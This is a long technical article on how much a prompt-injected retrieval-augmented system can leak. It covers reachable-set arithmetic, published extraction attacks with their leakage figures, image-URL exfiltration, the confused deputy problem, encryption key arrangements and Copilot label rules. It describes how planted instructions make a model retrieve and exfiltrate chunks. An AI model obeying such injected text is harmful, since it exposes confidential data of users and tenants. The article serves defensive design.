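# Limiting what an attacker can read from a retrieval-augmented system after a successful prompt injection

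## How retrieval works and where an injected instruction acts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store and gives them to a language model together with the user's question. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on its training data, which stops at a cut-off date and seldom includes a company's contracts, support tickets or personnel rules. Retrieval lets the model answer from such documents, including ones added the same day, without retraining.

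Retrieval also creates a security problem called prompt injection. The software puts the text it fetches into the model's prompt, and the model may obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in that text. Filters and training make this rarer, but Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The US standards institute's list of mitigations (NIST, 2025) includes designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it. Designers who follow that advice have to work out how much an attacker can read after a successful injection, and whether encrypting or dividing the document store reduces that amount. The answers depend largely on where in the system the text is readable and under whose login.

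### One question from start to finish

Before anyone asks a question, an ingestion job reads the company's documents and cuts them into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as single units. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts about similar things have embeddings that are close together. The job then writes the embeddings to a vector database, which can return the ones nearest to a query's embedding. The job also stores the text of each chunk, either in the same database or in a separate store, because the language model will need it later.

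Now an employee asks how many days of parental leave she gets. The application has the question embedded in the same way and passes the resulting numbers to the database, which scores the stored embeddings for similarity and returns the k highest-scoring chunks (top-k retrieval). The application pastes the text of those chunks into the prompt next to her question, and the model writes an answer. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, express this as two functions. A retriever R takes the question q and the whole collection D and returns a small set of documents, and a generator G produces the answer y from the question and that set:

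$$\mathcal{R}(q, \mathcal{D}) \mapsto D_q, \qquad y = \mathcal{G}(q, D_q)$$

The model receives only the documents that the retriever returns, not the whole collection. A limit built into the retriever therefore holds whatever an attacker makes the model do, while a limit that relies on the model works only if the model behaves as intended. In systems where the model writes its own search queries, it can call the retriever many times in one session, but the retriever's limit still applies to each call.

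The table below shows a common arrangement with encryption at rest turned on. Encryption at rest covers stored files and backups, and the database decrypts the data whenever it answers a permitted query.

| Step | State of the text | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting documents into chunks | Readable in the ingestion job | The job's own, often with access to every source folder |
| Embedding the chunks | Readable to the embedding model, which may belong to an outside provider | The job's key for the embedding service |
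| Storing chunks and embeddings | Encrypted on disk and in backups; readable in the server's memory during use | The job's write access to the database |
| Embedding the question | Readable | The application's key for the embedding service |
| Finding the nearest k chunks | Readable inside the database server | Usually the application's login to the database |
| Building the prompt | Readable in the application | The application's own |
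| Writing the answer | Readable to the model | The application's key for the model |
| Showing the answer | Readable to the user, and often in logs and chat histories | The user's login |

Encrypted network connections protect the text between these machines, but each machine decrypts what it receives. At rest, then, the text is ciphertext in one row of eight. (Encrypted vector search, which finds near neighbours without showing the server the plain embeddings, would alter the search row. The prompt would still contain plain text.)

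The last column is just as important. The employee's identity is present when she types the question and when she reads the answer, but in between, the application often queries the database with its own login, called a service credential, which commonly has wider rights than any single user. Unless a developer has arranged for her identity to be passed along, the database cannot distinguish her query from a colleague's.

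Researchers have paid uneven attention to these steps. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and traced leaks to the source documents, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the answer and the user's own prompt. They found relatively few proposals for protecting embeddings and none for protecting the original chunks they point to. This gap is surprising because the chunks contain the sentences an attacker would want. Their search ended in July 2025, so later work may have begun to fill the gap.

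### Direct and indirect injection

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Parameterised queries guarantee that the database engine treats the input as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Delimiters and special training add a distinction, but an attacker can look for wording that gets past it.

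In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the system who types the hostile instruction and reads the result directly. NIST notes that simply asking is often enough to extract database rows or the text of a PDF that the system fetched only to summarise.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker, who may have no access to the system, writes an instruction into content that the system will read while serving someone else. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes attackers getting text into a document store by publishing a web page that the system indexes or by submitting a support ticket or product review through the normal form. The text can stay in the store for months. A filter that inspects only what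 users type will miss it, and one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

A planted chunk must still rank among the top k chunks to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier demonstrations for showing what happens after retrieval without showing that ordinary questions would retrieve the planted text. This criticism concerns how often indirect injection works, not how much an attacker can read when it does.

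Direct and indirect injections also break different rules. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines an injection as indirect when the system follows an instruction from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An injection is direct when an authorised user's input conflicts with higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. Under these definitions, the same words, such as the paper's example "delete this file", may be an attack in one setting and a legitimate request in another. This is one reason why a filter that checks only wording either blocks useful work or lets attacks through.

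Only a minority of published attacks are designed mainly to read the store. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 64 papers whose main subject is an attack. In 42 of them, the attacker plants content before retrieval, mostly to make the system give wrong answers. The main aim is to infer or extract protected knowledge in only 16.

### Getting the text out

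Unlike a direct attacker, an indirect attacker cannot see the model's answer, which appears on the victim's screen. He therefore also needs an exit channel, any route by which retrieved text can reach him. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating outward, such as web requests, image loads or clickable links. An image works because its web address can contain text. The injected instruction tells the model to include an image whose address ends with the contents of a retrieved chunk. When the victim's browser requests that address from the attacker's server, the request delivers the chunk.

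OpenAI's guidance on designing agents to resist prompt injection makes the same distinction between a "source", through which the attacker influences the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI's product warns users about unverified links that may carry parts of their conversation, which OpenAI calls a "quiet leak" in its explanation of link safety.

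Willison lists incidents in more than a dozen commercial assistants and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the exit through which data left. This repair is sensible but partial, because the session can still retrieve everything it could before. An overlooked exit, or a new tool that can send messages, exposes the same chunks again. The repair also doesn't stop a direct attacker, who reads the retrieved data in the answer itself.

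### The confused deputy

An attacker who plants an instruction in a support ticket has no account on the system and relies on the application's access instead. A program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them is known in computer security as a confused deputy.

The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user, asked where to put some debugging output, typed the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing data. Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. The error occurred because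 the compiler held authority from both its operators and its user, and had no way to indicate which it was using.

Like Hardy's compiler, a RAG application holds a service credential from its operators and acts on a request from its user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds a factor that was absent from the compiler case, untrusted content mixed into the same context, and works through an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who is calling, but it cannot determine that a stranger's email prompted the call. If the injected text asked for a search instead, the database would receive a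 valid login and a well-formed query, and would return the chunks.

Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry its own authority, so that a user who names a file must also hand over the right to open it. It is doubtful that any such remedy can work inside a language model. David C calls the model "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, give a further reason. The model chooses what to request probabilistically, so passing any number of tests can show that failure is infrequent but not that it is impossible. They therefore assume that the attacker has complete control over which tools the model calls and with what arguments, and examine what the attacker can still reach.

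If the service checks each request against the rights of the user p, their answer is

$$\mathrm{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in \mathcal{E}(p)} \mathrm{Rows}(t)$$

A tenant t is a customer or business unit whose data must stay separate from others' on shared infrastructure, and E(p) is the set of tenants whose data p may read. One successful injection exposes the data of every tenant in E(p), including those unrelated to the task. In the system that Baig and colleagues study, an agent acting for the manager of a property portfolio reaches every property in it. If the service checks only its own credential, the injection exposes everything the application may read.

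For a RAG system, the corresponding quantity is the reachable set, meaning all chunks that the retrieval layer would return to a given session for some query. This set is an upper limit on what an attacker can retrieve through that session. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT pass on secrets from a conversation fail, and a hijacked session, in which the model follows the attacker's instruction, may end long before it has retrieved the whole set. But a designer can calculate the limit from permissions alone, without predicting how often future models will follow injected instructions.

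### Four attackers and one document store

Arzanipour and colleagues classify adversaries by how much of the system's internals they can see and how much they already know about its data. This suits their purpose of defining attacks formally, but it is too coarse for choosing between encryption and partitions. The attacker's position in relation to the database matters more for that choice. A thief with a backup tape and an administrator logged in to the running server both count as insiders because they can see stored embeddings, but encryption at rest can stop only the thief.

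| Attacker | What the attacker has | Where the attacker meets the text |
|---|---|---|
| Disk thief | A stolen disk or backup, without the running database | Stored files |
| Server operator | Control of the running database server, as its administrator, its host or an intruder | The server's memory and every search it performs |
| Other tenant | A valid login and ordinary query access to the shared system | Search results |
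| Injector | An instruction that the model follows in some session | The prompt, and through the application any search the session can make |

The other tenant only asks questions, but he can read data he shouldn't if the permissions are wrong. Bodea and colleagues describe this risk as overlooked in vector databases. In the threat model of Baig and colleagues, the injector can put any text before the model, forge web requests, hold a low-level login and read everything the tools return to the agent, but he cannot run code on the server or obtain the database credentials. An attacker who could do either would effectively be a server operator. One person can also hold two positions. For example, another tenant who types a hostile instruction becomes a direct injector.

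Suppose a company keeps 50,000 chunks in one store. Of these, 1,000 are company-wide, and each of ten departments has 4,900 of its own. An employee is allowed to read the company-wide chunks and those of her department, 5,900 in all, or 11.8% of the store. The system returns 5 chunks per query.

An employee in sales asks a question that retrieves a planted support ticket, and the model follows the instruction in it. If the search is limited to chunks she has permission to read, the attacker can reach 5,900 chunks. If the search runs under the service credential with no further check, the attacker can reach 50,000. The limit of 5 chunks per search slows the attacker but doesn't reduce either total, since a hijacked session can search again. Disk encryption may keep a thief from reading a stolen disk, but it doesn't reduce either total because the database decrypts what it needs for any permitted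 query, including this one.

Each measure, whether encryption, a partition or a permission check, should therefore be judged by whether it reduces the number of chunks that the retrieval layer will return to a hijacked session or only protects the store from someone outside the application.

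## Estimating what a hijacked session can read

Permissions fix the size of the reachable set, but a short session cannot read all of it. The retriever returns k chunks per search, so N searches return at most k × N chunks, and fewer if some chunks come back more than once. The loss L from one session therefore cannot exceed the smaller of two ceilings, where S is the reachable set:

$$L \le \min(|S|,\; k \times N)$$

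Suppose the sales employee's hijacked session makes 200 searches. At 5 chunks per search, the attacker gets at most 1,000 distinct chunks. A permission filter, which removes chunks the user may not read, doesn't change that limit, but it restricts the results to her 5,900 chunks instead of the whole store of 50,000. If the searches spread evenly over the unfiltered store, about 882 of the 1,000 chunks would belong to other departments, compared with none if the filter were in place.

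Repeated results reduce the count slightly more in the smaller set. If each search returned 5 chunks at random, 200 searches would yield about 990 distinct chunks from 50,000 and about 920 from 5,900. The filter reduces the count more in long sessions, because reading all 5,900 chunks takes at least 1,180 searches, compared with at least 10,000 for all 50,000.

If a search tool lets the model choose how many results to retrieve, the k × N ceiling should use the largest number the tool accepts as k. The number of chunks also does not measure harm, because an attacker who wants one salary list may need only one well-aimed search.

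### How close measured attacks come

Early extraction attacks sent questions from fixed public lists and often retrieved the same chunks again. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated attack that searches more selectively. The program extracts topics from the chunks it has already obtained, generates new questions about those topics, and gives less weight to topics that bring back duplicates. It stops when no topic has any weight left. The attacker needs no knowledge of the target's models and can run the program on a home computer. Later studies use this attack, called the Pirates attack below, as a baseline.

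*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five other published attacks under the same conditions. The comparison used fourteen language models and four document collections, covering science, medicine, finance and corporate email. Six models were tested on all four collections, and the other eight only on the medical one. Each attack had 200 queries, the retriever returned 5 chunks per query, and the attacker could only submit questions and read answers. The main results are averaged over three versions of the system: a plain retriever, one with a reranker that reorders the results, and one that also rewrites the question before searching.

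Three of their measures matter most for an estimate. Retrieval coverage is the number of distinct chunks that the queries retrieve, divided by k × N. Leak triggering is the share of queries for which the answer reproduces at least one retrieved chunk, meaning more than half of the chunk's words in their original order. Cumulative leakage is the number of distinct chunks that the answers reproduce, again divided by k × N. If C<sub>i</sub> is the set of chunks that query i retrieves and L<sub>i</sub> the subset that the answer reproduces, then

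$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_i C_i\right|}{kN}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_i L_i\right|}{kN} \approx \text{triggering} \times \text{coverage}$$

The approximation comes from experiments. The table shows it for the Pirates attack on the Enron collection of 577,401 corporate emails. The last column gives the leakage for RAG-Thief, another adaptive attack, on the same emails.

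| Model | Triggering | Coverage | Product | Measured leakage | Leakage under RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 100% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.0% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 83.2% | 3.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.4% | 84.9% | 75.1% | 73.7% | 28.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.5% | 88.8% | 77.7% | 70.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 58.5% | 81.2% | 47.5% | 46.2% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0% | 75.4% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 64.4% |

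The product is a little too high in every row, as expected from the definitions, because a query counts as triggered even if the answer reproduces only one of the five chunks. The error grows when a model tends to copy only part of what it receives. In a separate test of optional components, Qwen-3-32B leaked on 26.0% of queries to the scientific collection, with coverage of 82.8%. The product is 21.5%, but the measured leakage was 5.9%. For a designer who knows only triggering and coverage, their product is therefore a high estimate.

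Zhang and colleagues also paired each attack's questions with every attack's instruction to copy, using one model and the scientific collection. The Pirates questions covered between 62.3% and 63.4% of k × N with every instruction, but leakage ranged from 29.8% to 63.2%. In that test, the instruction determined how much the model leaked of the text that the questions had brought into the prompt.

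Applied to the running example, GPT-5.1's 83.2% gives 832 chunks out of the possible 1,000. That is 1.7% of the unfiltered store or 14.1% of the filtered set. But Enron is more than eleven times the size of the example store, and a large collection makes it easier to keep finding new chunks. Collections closer in size give lower figures for the same model and attack:

| | Without a filter | With a filter |
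|---|---|---|
| Reachable set | 50,000 | 5,900 |
| Ceiling from 200 searches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Estimate from Enron | 832 | 832 |
| Collection closest in size | Financial, 57,638 documents | Scientific, 5,183 documents |
| Leakage there | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| Resulting estimate | 584 | 454 |

These collections differ in subject as well as size, so the gap between 584 and 454 is only a rough estimate of the filter's effect on quantity. The gap is still much smaller than the difference between reading one department's documents and reading ten departments'.

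The attacker's knowledge of the retriever can also change the estimate. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) measured retrieval, copying and the combined result separately. Its retrieval measure, like coverage in *LeakDojo*, divides the number of distinct chunks by the number of all chunks returned. Averaged over medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries, this measure ranged from 11.7% for randomly generated sentences to 60.9% for DGEA. DGEA is an attack that adjusts a query's words to move its embedding away from chunks already taken.

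In the main *LeakDojo* results, DGEA covered only about 5% to 17%, probably because Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker no information about the target's configuration. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA's coverage falls sharply unless the attacker uses the same embedding model as the target. Attacks that use natural questions depend much less on this match. Keeping the embedding model's name private may therefore hinder DGEA, but it gives little protection against the Pirates attack, which achieved the figures above without that information.

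Published coverage figures are also likely to rise. Qi and colleagues added a requirement to their six attacks that each new query differ from earlier ones, and coverage rose for all six. It rose from 60.9% to 67.2% for DGEA and from 56.9% to 71.8% for an attack that targets randomly chosen embeddings.

### Models, summaries and detectors

The choice of model is unlikely to prevent leakage, because how much a model leaks depends on the attack. The Pirates attack reached 88.3% leakage with Gemini-3-flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3, while RAG-Thief extracted 64.4% from DeepSeek-V3 and 3.3% from GPT-5.1. Coverage varies far less between models than triggering does, so most of the difference comes from which wording a model follows. With the more successful attack for each model, leakage on Enron ranges from 64.4% to 88.3%. An attacker can try several wordings, so a model's highest figure is a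 safer basis for planning than its average.

Models that follow instructions well tend to leak more. Across the models they tested, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.578 (p = 0.039) between leak triggering and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Squaring r suggests that instruction-following accounts for about a third of the variation. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that when an attack explicitly asked for copying, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more of the retrieved text than two smaller open models, and attributed this to stronger instruction-following. Both results are reasons to measure leakage again after a model upgrade, though neither proves that a given upgrade will increase it.

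The optional component that lowered leakage most in *LeakDojo* was a summariser that condenses the chunks before the model reads them. On the financial collection, it cut leakage from Gemma-3-27B from 39.2% to 8.5%, but faithfulness, a score for how well answers keep to the retrieved material, fell from 89.6% to 78.5%. Faithfulness fell more on the scientific collection, from 86.4% to 41.4%, while leakage dropped from 20.2% to 0.9%. On the medical collection, leakage from Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 rose slightly.

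These reductions overstate the protection for short, valuable facts. Zhang and colleagues told the summariser to copy relevant passages word for word where possible and to keep all numbers and dates exactly. A salary could therefore pass through the summariser into the answer, and the leakage measure would not count it unless the answer reproduced half of the original chunk. Redacting chosen details from the text before generation addresses such facts more directly.

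Qi and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the application instructs the answering model to summarise retrieved text instead of repeating it. With a Vietnamese medical collection and random queries, the share of retrieved text that the model copied fell from 100% to 4.17%. With a Chinese collection, it fell only from 60.71% to 36.08%. The retriever returned as many distinct chunks as before both times, so the reduction depended entirely on the model following the application's instruction over the attacker's.

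Detectors that stopped the standard attacks in *LeakDojo* failed against reworded versions.

Individual figures also vary more than their decimal places suggest. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, leakage in one configuration ranged from 39.4% to 56.5% with no steady trend. They consider this effect small, but in the example it amounts to 171 chunks.

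### When the session runs longer

A patient direct attacker with an account can send many more than 200 queries. When Zhang and colleagues extended the Pirates attack to 6,000 queries, coverage rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 62.7% after 2,000 and 83.7% after 6,000. The last thousand queries added only 1.5 percentage points.

Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, studied longer attacks on five stores of 1,000 documents each. Their attack makes new queries by altering words in chunks it has already obtained, so the attacker does not need a language model to write questions. They ran the Pirates attack on the same stores:

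| Store | k | Queries allowed | Share extracted: SNAPRAG / Pirates | Queries per new chunk: SNAPRAG / Pirates | Queries to extract half: SNAPRAG / Pirates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 3 | 2,000 | 69.7% / 61.0% | 2.87 / 3.28 | 997 / 1,379 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 2,000 | 68.5% / 53.2% | 2.92 / 3.76 | 942 / 1,671 |
| Mixed topics | 5 | 2,000 | 79.3% / 71.6% | 2.52 / 2.79 | 453 / 798 |
| COVID research | 10 | 1,000 | 92.1% / 51.9% | 1.09 / 1.93 | 219 / 923 |
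| Scientific papers | 10 | 1,000 | 96.9% / 41.7% | 1.03 / 2.40 | 208 / 1,409 |

The percentages here are shares of the store, whereas those in *LeakDojo* are shares of k × N, the maximum number of chunks that N queries could return. SNAPRAG's 969 documents from the last store would count as 9.7% leakage in *LeakDojo*, because 1,000 queries at k = 10 could return 10,000 chunks. GPT-5.1's 83.2% in *LeakDojo* amounts to about 832 emails, or 0.14% of the Enron collection. Anyone applying a published percentage to a different store therefore needs to know its denominator.

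Comparing queries per new chunk requires similar care. The Pirates attack on GPT-5.1 used 200 queries for about 832 emails, or roughly 0.24 queries per new chunk, far fewer than any result in the SNAPRAG table. Most of the difference probably reflects how much of each store remained unread. On the store of scientific papers, SNAPRAG needed 208 queries for the first 500 documents and another 792 for the next 469, or about four times as many queries per new document. The same slowdown would begin sooner in a filtered set of 5,900 chunks than in a store of 50,000, but an attacker with several thousand queries could still read most of a department's documents.

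Moderation did little to reduce extraction on some stores. Coşğun and colleagues added a model that screened both the prompt and the answer for unsafe content. On the Wikipedia store, it blocked 40.8% of SNAPRAG's queries and reduced the share extracted from 68.5% to 50.7%. On the scientific papers, it blocked 1.2% of queries, and the share extracted fell from 96.9% to 96.3%.

Measures based on copied words can also miss leaks. Coşğun and colleagues tested RAGCrawler, an attack that collects information from ordinary-looking answers without asking for the source text. It recovered at most 1.0% of any store word for word, but the retrievals behind its useful answers covered between 38.4% and 84.1% of the documents. The retrieval figures may overstate the loss because they count every document retrieved for a useful answer, even those that contributed nothing to it. For a store of confidential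 facts, the true loss lies between the word-for-word and retrieval figures.

### From direct attacks to planted instructions

All of these experiments measure direct injection, and an indirect attacker may get much less. In a system that searches once per question, the victim's question retrieves 5 chunks, including the planted one, so the attacker gains at most 4 others. If the model writes its own searches, N can grow to whatever limit the application sets, but the attacker still needs an exit channel to get the text out.

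The indirect attacker also loses the feedback that makes adaptive attacks efficient. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for systems that retrieve and return images. An attacker who hides the instruction in an image that someone else submits cannot adjust later queries based on earlier results. The paper's adaptive attack recovered up to 5.6 times as many distinct items as a non-adaptive baseline, which gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps, but these experiments too used direct queries. A model that searches repeatedly could perhaps adapt within the hijacked session using its own search results, but the direct experiments did not measure this.

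An attacker can make up for short sessions by hijacking several of them. The permission filter limits each session separately, so if employees in all ten departments retrieve the planted chunk, their reachable sets together contain all 50,000 chunks. The estimate should then include the searches in every hijacked session and use the union of their reachable sets.

The experiments also used older models than those companies now deploy. The newest models in *LeakDojo* are GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-flash. Qi and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4o, and Coşğun and colleagues used only open models with at most 8 billion parameters. None of the three studies included a Claude model or the current flagship models from OpenAI and Google. Newer models may resist requests to copy, or they may leak more because they follow instructions better. Until someone tests the model in use, a designer can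 plan for the full k × N. In the example, that is 1,000 chunks, only about a fifth more than the 832 expected at GPT-5.1's measured rate.

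## What encrypting stored documents protects against

In the running example, a hijacked session that makes 200 searches can read up to 1,000 chunks. Encrypting the stored documents lowers that number only if something prevents the system from decrypting some of them for that session. Most systems have no such restriction. Whether one exists depends on who holds the keys and what a requester must prove before using one.

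### Envelope encryption step by step

Databases and cloud storage services commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. To store chunks this way:

1. The database obtains a random data key d and encrypts the chunks with it.
2. A key management service, a separate system that keeps a master key m to itself, encrypts d with m. The result is called a wrapped key.
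3. The database stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted chunks. It keeps the plain copy of d only in memory.

With E for encryption, the disk then contains

$$c = E_d(\text{chunk}), \qquad w = E_m(d)$$

To read a chunk, the database sends w to the key service, which checks the database's login, unwraps the key and returns d. The database then decrypts c with d. Most databases keep d in memory after the first use, because calling the key service for every query would be slow.

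The second key makes administration easier. To replace the master key, the key service only has to rewrap a data key of a few dozen bytes, so the database does not have to re-encrypt every document. The key service can also log each request and refuse later ones.

Suppose the planted support ticket contains an instruction to search for salary bands. The application embeds the phrase and sends the query to the database under its service credential, which the database accepts. If the database doesn't already have d in memory, it requests the key from the key service, which authenticates the database and unwraps the key. The database ranks the embeddings, decrypts the five nearest chunks and returns them. The application pastes them into the prompt.

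The key service's second check does nothing to fix the confused deputy problem, because it verifies only the database. A stronger cipher would not help either, because the model needs plaintext to answer.

### Who can use the keys

A company can arrange its encryption keys in roughly four ways. In the simplest, the cloud provider creates and holds the master key. In the second, the customer manages one master key for the whole store, and the provider's database has permission to use it. In the third, each tenant has a separate key, so that sales documents and payroll documents have different ones. In the fourth, the key service releases a key only when a user has logged in and asked for something she is allowed to read.

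The table compares these arrangements for the store of 50,000 chunks, treating the ten departments as tenants. It assumes the database has no permission filter, so any reduction comes from the keys alone.

| Arrangement | Disk thief | Server operator | Other tenant | Injector in a sales session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider holds the key | Gets ciphertext | Can read everything | No protection from the key | 50,000 chunks |
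| Customer manages one key | Gets ciphertext | Can read everything until the customer disables the key | No protection from the key | 50,000 chunks |
| One key per tenant | Gets ciphertext | Can read tenants whose keys are in memory | Cannot decrypt others' chunks, if his login determines the key | 5,900 chunks, or 50,000 if the application can use every key |
| Key released for the authenticated user | Gets ciphertext | Can read what active sessions decrypt | Cannot decrypt chunks outside his own rights | 5,900 chunks, or 50,000 if the application can use every key |

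The first column applies only if the thief did not also steal a usable key. If a backup includes an unprotected copy of the master key, the thief can decrypt everything in it.

Tenant keys and user keys limit an injected instruction only under two conditions. Decryption must depend on the requester's identity, and the application must not be able to use every key on its own. Let K<sub>u</sub> be the keys that the key service releases for user u's authenticated session, and K<sub>app</sub> the keys that the application can use without her. If the retrieval layer would return the set S to the session, the session can read

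$$\mathrm{Readable}(u) = \{\,c \in S : \mathrm{key}(c) \in K_u \cup K_{\mathrm{app}}\,\}$$

The company in the example needs eleven keys, one for the company-wide chunks and one for each department. The sales employee's login releases two of them, which decrypt 5,900 chunks. If the application also holds all eleven keys so that it can serve anyone, it can decrypt all 50,000 chunks regardless of who logs in.

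Caching keys can lead to an exposure somewhere in between. Suppose the application requests keys per user but keeps them in memory for the rest of the day. Once people from sales and two other departments have logged in, a lookup that doesn't check which session obtained a key could give the hijacked session the company-wide chunks and those of all three departments, 15,700 in all. To prevent this, the application has to tie each cached key to the session that obtained it.

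The user's identity also has to come from a source that the model cannot change. If the model can write the user's name in the request to the key service, an injected instruction can make it write someone else's name, such as that of the head of payroll. Ordinary code can avoid this by attaching a token signed by the login system. This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, since the request then carries the user's authority instead of the application's.

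Moving decryption to the user's machine keeps the provider from reading the files but doesn't by itself limit what an injection can read. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) proposes a design in which the user encrypts her files before uploading them. The cloud returns the k best matches as ciphertext, and she decrypts them locally to build the prompt. The cloud never has the key, but a hijacked session on her machine can use it and could read any file that its searches retrieve.

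### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents on behalf of the signed-in user. A company can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to a file, and the label can encrypt the file and set what each person may do with it. For Copilot to return text from an encrypted file, Microsoft requires the user to have both the VIEW right, which lets her open the file, and the EXTRACT right, which lets her copy text from it. If she has only VIEW, Microsoft lets Copilot give her only a link. Microsoft applies the same rule to Copilot Cowork, a related product.

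Many users will have the EXTRACT right through settings that nobody chose with Copilot in mind. According to Microsoft, new encrypting labels default to the Editor permission level, which includes EXTRACT, as does Full control. In Outlook, the Encrypt-Only option includes it, but Do Not Forward doesn't. A user always has EXTRACT on files she encrypted herself, so Copilot can return them to her whatever restrictions she set for others.

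Customer-managed keys do not change this. Microsoft lists items encrypted with Customer Key, or with a root key that the customer supplies, as "eligible to be returned by Copilot". This is the case in the second row of the table above, where the customer controls the key but the service still has permission to use it.

With Double Key Encryption, a reader needs one key stored in Microsoft's Azure cloud and another that the customer controls through a separate key service, as Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* explains. When someone protects a document, Office encrypts the metadata that controls access to the content with the customer's public key, then encrypts the result with the Azure key. Microsoft's services can decrypt only the outer layer. Copilot cannot return a file protected this way, and it stops working in an Office app while such a file is open there.

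| Protection on the file or email | What Copilot can read for a user with access |
|---|---|
| Customer Key or the customer's own root key | The text |
| Encrypting label with VIEW and EXTRACT | The text |
| Encrypting label with VIEW only | No text; Copilot may give a link |
| S/MIME, a standard for encrypting email | Nothing |
| Password | Nothing, unless the user has the document open in the same app |
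| Double Key Encryption | Nothing, even when the document is open |

An instruction injected into an authorised user's session could therefore make the system read all the unencrypted material she can access, every labelled file on which she has both rights, and anything she encrypted herself. Files whose author chose the permissions individually are mostly out of reach until the user opens them or names them in her request. A link to a VIEW-only file still reveals that the file exists.

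Double Key Encryption removes the most sensitive files from that set, but it suits only a small part of the store because the company loses content search, indexing, legal discovery, joint editing in the browser and malware scanning of attachments for those files. Microsoft suggests it for highly sensitive data, which it estimates at about 5% of a typical organisation's total. If the same share applied to the sales employee's 5,900 chunks, a hijacked session could no longer read 295 of them, which may be the ones that matter most, but could still read the other 5,605.

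Usage rights alone would give an administrator too low an estimate of what a session can reach, because Microsoft lists several exceptions:

- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels or encryption on data that arrives from outside sources through plugins and connectors.
- If a file has a label that does not encrypt, such as "General", and someone has restricted it separately, Copilot Chat can return its text to a user who has VIEW but not EXTRACT.
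- In the Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted content from the active tab without EXTRACT, unless the company has set up data loss prevention there.
- Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks the rights of the person asking but not those of everyone else who can see the answer.

The last exception could also give an attacker a way to get data out. If he is a member of the channel, he can read an answer that the agent drew from files he has no permission to open.

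Software checks can also fail. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports a bug from January 2026 that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders, despite policies meant to block this. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by WFMD that the user had written the emails. The bug therefore seems to have exposed people's own mail to their own sessions, which is a risk when a session is following an attacker's instruction. A similar bug could not expose a double-key file, because Microsoft's service would still lack the customer's key.

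### A proof and its adversary

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) proposes SAG, which it describes as the first provably secure framework for RAG. SAG gives each user a private, encrypted collection alongside a public one that everyone can search. Before upload, the user's software encrypts the text and embedding of every chunk with AES, the standard symmetric cipher.

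The encryption has two versions. In the chained version, the software derives a first key from the user's master key, and each encrypted chunk contains the key to the next, so the server can decrypt the whole collection in order, starting from the first key. In the isolated version, every chunk has an independent key, and the user's software sends the keys to the server when she wants to search.

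In both versions, when a user sends a query, the server authenticates her, decrypts her entire private collection, combines it with the public one and ranks all the chunks against her question. It then passes the k best chunks to the language model as plain text.

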